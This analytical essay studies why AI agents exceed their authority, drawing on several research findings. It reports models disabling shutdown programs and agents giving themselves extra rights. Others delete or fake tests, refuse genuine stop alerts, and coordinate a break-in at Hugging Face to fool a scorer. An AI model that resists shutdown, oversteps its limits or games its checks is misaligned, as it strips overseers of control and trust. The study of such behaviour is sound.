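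A simple choice rule helps distinguish agents that are mistaken about the rules from agents that care little about them. An agent takes the access if *b* > *f* × *c*, where *b* is how much the access helps with the task, *f* is the probability the agent gives to the access being forbidden, and *c* is the weight it gives to following rules. Suppose *b* is 1. A mistaken agent has a *c* of 10 but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the access is forbidden, so *f* × *c* is 0.5 and it takes the access. A careless agent knows the access is forbidden, so its *f* is 1, but it takes the access too because its *c* is only 0.5.

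If Ruth says plainly that the fund is off limits, the mistaken agent counts 10 against the access and stops, while the careless one carries on. If she pays the invoice herself, *b* falls to zero for both agents, and only an agent with a drive for power would still take the access. Language models may contain nothing like these three numbers, but researchers can make the same two changes by clarifying the rule and removing the reason to break it.

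### Resisting shutdown during a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown program and kept working on the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 tests.

Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the shutdown program, although OpenAI has written that it is important for people to be able to turn an agent off. One of them, codex-mini, disabled it in 47% of tests even when told to allow shutdown with tasks unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction, and three other models never resisted, with or without it.

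A model that shut down could not finish the problems it was given, and researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
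| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown comes only after they are finished) | 100% |

To comply, Gemini had to ask for the next problem immediately, which would trigger the shutdown. Even saving its answers first counted as a failure, so its 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every trial of the last three versions, with 500 trials of each.

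Resistance to shutdown stopped when the researchers made clear what took priority or removed the reason to resist. This is better explained by the model being unsure what to do about its unfinished task than by it valuing its own survival. Gemini's written reasoning supports this reading. In a third of the trials where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

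Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than their own, so small differences in wording matter a great deal. Palisade also found that every model it tested resisted more after a warning that it would "never run again". Palisade thought the models had probably recognised an unrealistic story, though the result looks like a survival drive. One commenter rewrote the instructions as a points scheme in which a model that had received a shutdown notice could score only by letting the shutdown happen. Under that scheme, a very similar warning did not noticeably increase resistance.

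People disagreed about how reassuring this was. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish some maths problems is already treating survival as a means to an end, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Some thought the danger was manageable if people can set a model's limits in plain words. Others pointed out that the successful instructions dealt specifically with shutdown, and that nobody can list in advance every useful step they don't want a model to take.

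### Running a computer with more rights than necessary

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested for a wider range of behaviour. Seven models maintained a computer inside a sealed test environment, with tasks such as setting up a user account or finding the program that was slowing the machine down. An agent counted as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task needed. For example, an agent might create a restricted account for an auditor and then give itself unlimited rights.

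Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. In one condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate a model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, they included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third condition included both, and the fourth included neither.

An AI judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers overturned 11 of these, even though the researchers had already adjusted the judge's instructions to reduce false alarms. That left 40 cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate check, the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged every run.

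Judging by its rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 22 of the 40 cases, and much of what it did looks like a misread instruction. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, treated the list as permission to start them, and guessed what each required from its name. Azarm and colleagues regard this as hallucination rather than strategy, and say that Gemini's score would have been lower if they had counted hallucinations separately.

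The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 14 tasks in the condition with neither message, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning about shortcuts alone, and 15 with both. These counts are too small to rule out a modest effect. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, responded to the threat by repairing earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, and wrote that it was doing so to avoid termination. It never concealed anything or gave itself extra rights.

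Difficulty mattered more, with models seeking power in 8.7% of cases when they needed 16 to 20 steps on a task and 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. This pattern would appear if agents use extra access as a means to finish the task, because they would turn to it when the usual method failed. But an agent that takes more steps also has more chances to overstep, and Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of the difference.

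By the judge's uncorrected scores, the seven models cheated on the tests about twice as often as they sought power, with averages of about 3.6% and 1.8%. GPT-5.2 struggled with one task for 15 steps, then deleted the test. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a program, so it made a fake one that gave the answers the test looked for. Neither model gained anything it could use later. Grok 4 Fast misbehaved least, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts.

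The models' misplaced confidence was clearest when they were told to stop. The researchers sent genuine security alerts, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded a signed message, a procedure that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempted fraud because they arrived as user messages, which were the only way the researchers could contact it once a conversation had begun.

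Opus wrote as though the alert was certainly fake, even though a correct code is evidence that an alert is real. Some suspicion was reasonable, since a thief could have learned the code. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately, as resistance to a change of goal. If they had counted them as resistance to termination, the low rates of power-seeking would look much less reassuring.

The rates are also accurate only if the judge missed almost no cases. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had cleared and assumed the rest were fine. If the judge was wrong about just 1% of the cleared tasks, the total would rise from 40 cases to about 67. The tasks were also short, with at most 25 steps each, which may leave an agent little time to benefit from extra access.

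### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

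Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could pass by the permitted route had little reason to look for another, and they mostly didn't look.

The agents had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the flaw, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

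| What the agent was looking for or responding to | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's code, or information about the scorer | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Whatever it might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| A chance to help other agents | 21 |

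Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They conclude that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, and describes the models' actions as a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. On either view, access to Hugging Face was a means to a passing score. The agents had largely abandoned the tasks' purpose, which is presumably why OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

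The 66 agents interested in shared infrastructure or credentials come closest to the theoretical idea of power as a means to almost any goal. Many agents did not clearly know how the break-in would help them and hoped to find something useful. But the agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest once others found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in its test, which is consistent with wanting access only as a means. The later decline of the whole attack is harder to interpret because many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably ended by an outside process.

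Some agents also risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also describes models that protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. OpenAI's agents may have learned to help one another in training. The company trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found that some had also learned to cooperate through improvised channels when that tool was switched off.

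### They knew it was outside the task

The August investigation found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one particular flaw, and that the agents often wrote that they were going beyond what the user had authorised. One agent acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent decided that the attack was part of the task. These findings contradict a suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating, in which case they might simply have misread their instructions.

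This is the careless agent from the repair fund example, which knows the rule but gives it too little weight. A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data, arguing that this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and none alerted a human.

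Selection may explain why the rule had so little effect. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds, which can reinforce the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it and without the model valuing control.

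After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models break into systems during ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI provides to customers. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, but the software changed too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wording. In the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions settled something the models were unsure about. The Hugging Face agents already knew they were out of bounds, so a reminder would have had to work differently, perhaps by giving the rule more weight.

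### Sure of success or sure of permission?

The agents' one large mistake was to think that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. They could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks, so the break-in was unnecessary even as a way of cheating. The mistake meets the first test, which is whether an error also harms the one who makes it, because agents spent effort on a problem that did not exist and some wrecked their own runs trying to solve it. But they had got the idea of such a scorer from a paper describing ExploitGym. They were wrong about how OpenAI would mark the test, and they could make that mistake without overrating their own ability or thinking they had permission.

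Individual agents' predictions were sometimes good and sometimes bad. One agent predicted, on very little evidence, when the next wave of computer resets would come, and other agents quickly showed that it was wrong. Another gave an over 90% chance that the group had found the right flags, and the group had. Two predictions are too few to show whether an agent is well calibrated.

An agent can greatly overrate its chances of success and still respect limits. Suppose Ruth's agent says it is 90% sure that each of 100 payments will go through, and only 60 do. The agent is badly overconfident, but it stays within its authority if it asks her before using the repair fund. An agent that predicts its results perfectly might still use the fund without asking.

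An agent that is overconfident about a task could stay within bounds for longer, because it would keep trying the permitted method. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had often concluded that the permitted method could not work. Many of them were probably right, since nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones that no model has solved. They seem to have gone out of bounds because they were accurately pessimistic about the task but would not give up.

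Researchers could test whether overconfidence makes agents exceed their authority by showing some agents, chosen at random, an accurate record of their past mistakes about what users would allow. If overconfidence is the cause, those agents should ask for permission more often and take less access. The record should make little difference to agents that already know they lack permission.

### How much an agent's reasoning reveals

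Much of this evidence comes from models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly in theirs about how to deceive the scorer and get past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. When an agent writes that it is going beyond its instructions and then does so, we can be fairly confident that it understood them.

Explanations that models give afterwards are less reliable. When Palisade asked models why they had disabled the shutdown program, many said they had needed to finish the task. One said it had been instructed to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to allow it. Others said they had ignored the instruction to allow a shutdown because it came from the user, and the developer's instructions take priority. But the models resisted even more often when Palisade put the same instruction in the developer's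 message, so that can't have been the real cause.

Interpreting the reasoning can introduce further errors. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many too long for a person to read in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The researchers found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable. They could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the records while testing ways to fool the scorer.

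So it is only weak evidence against a tendency to seek power that few agents wrote about wanting it for its own sake. The DeepMind researchers made better use of written reasoning. They used Gemini's reasoning to form a guess about why it resisted shutdown, then changed the instructions to test the guess. Researchers could similarly test the Hugging Face agents by giving them solvable tasks and the same opportunities to reach other systems. If the agents wanted access only in order to pass, most should leave those systems alone, as the figures on unsolved tasks suggest. Wijk and colleagues could not try this with the research model behind most of the attack, because they had no access to it.
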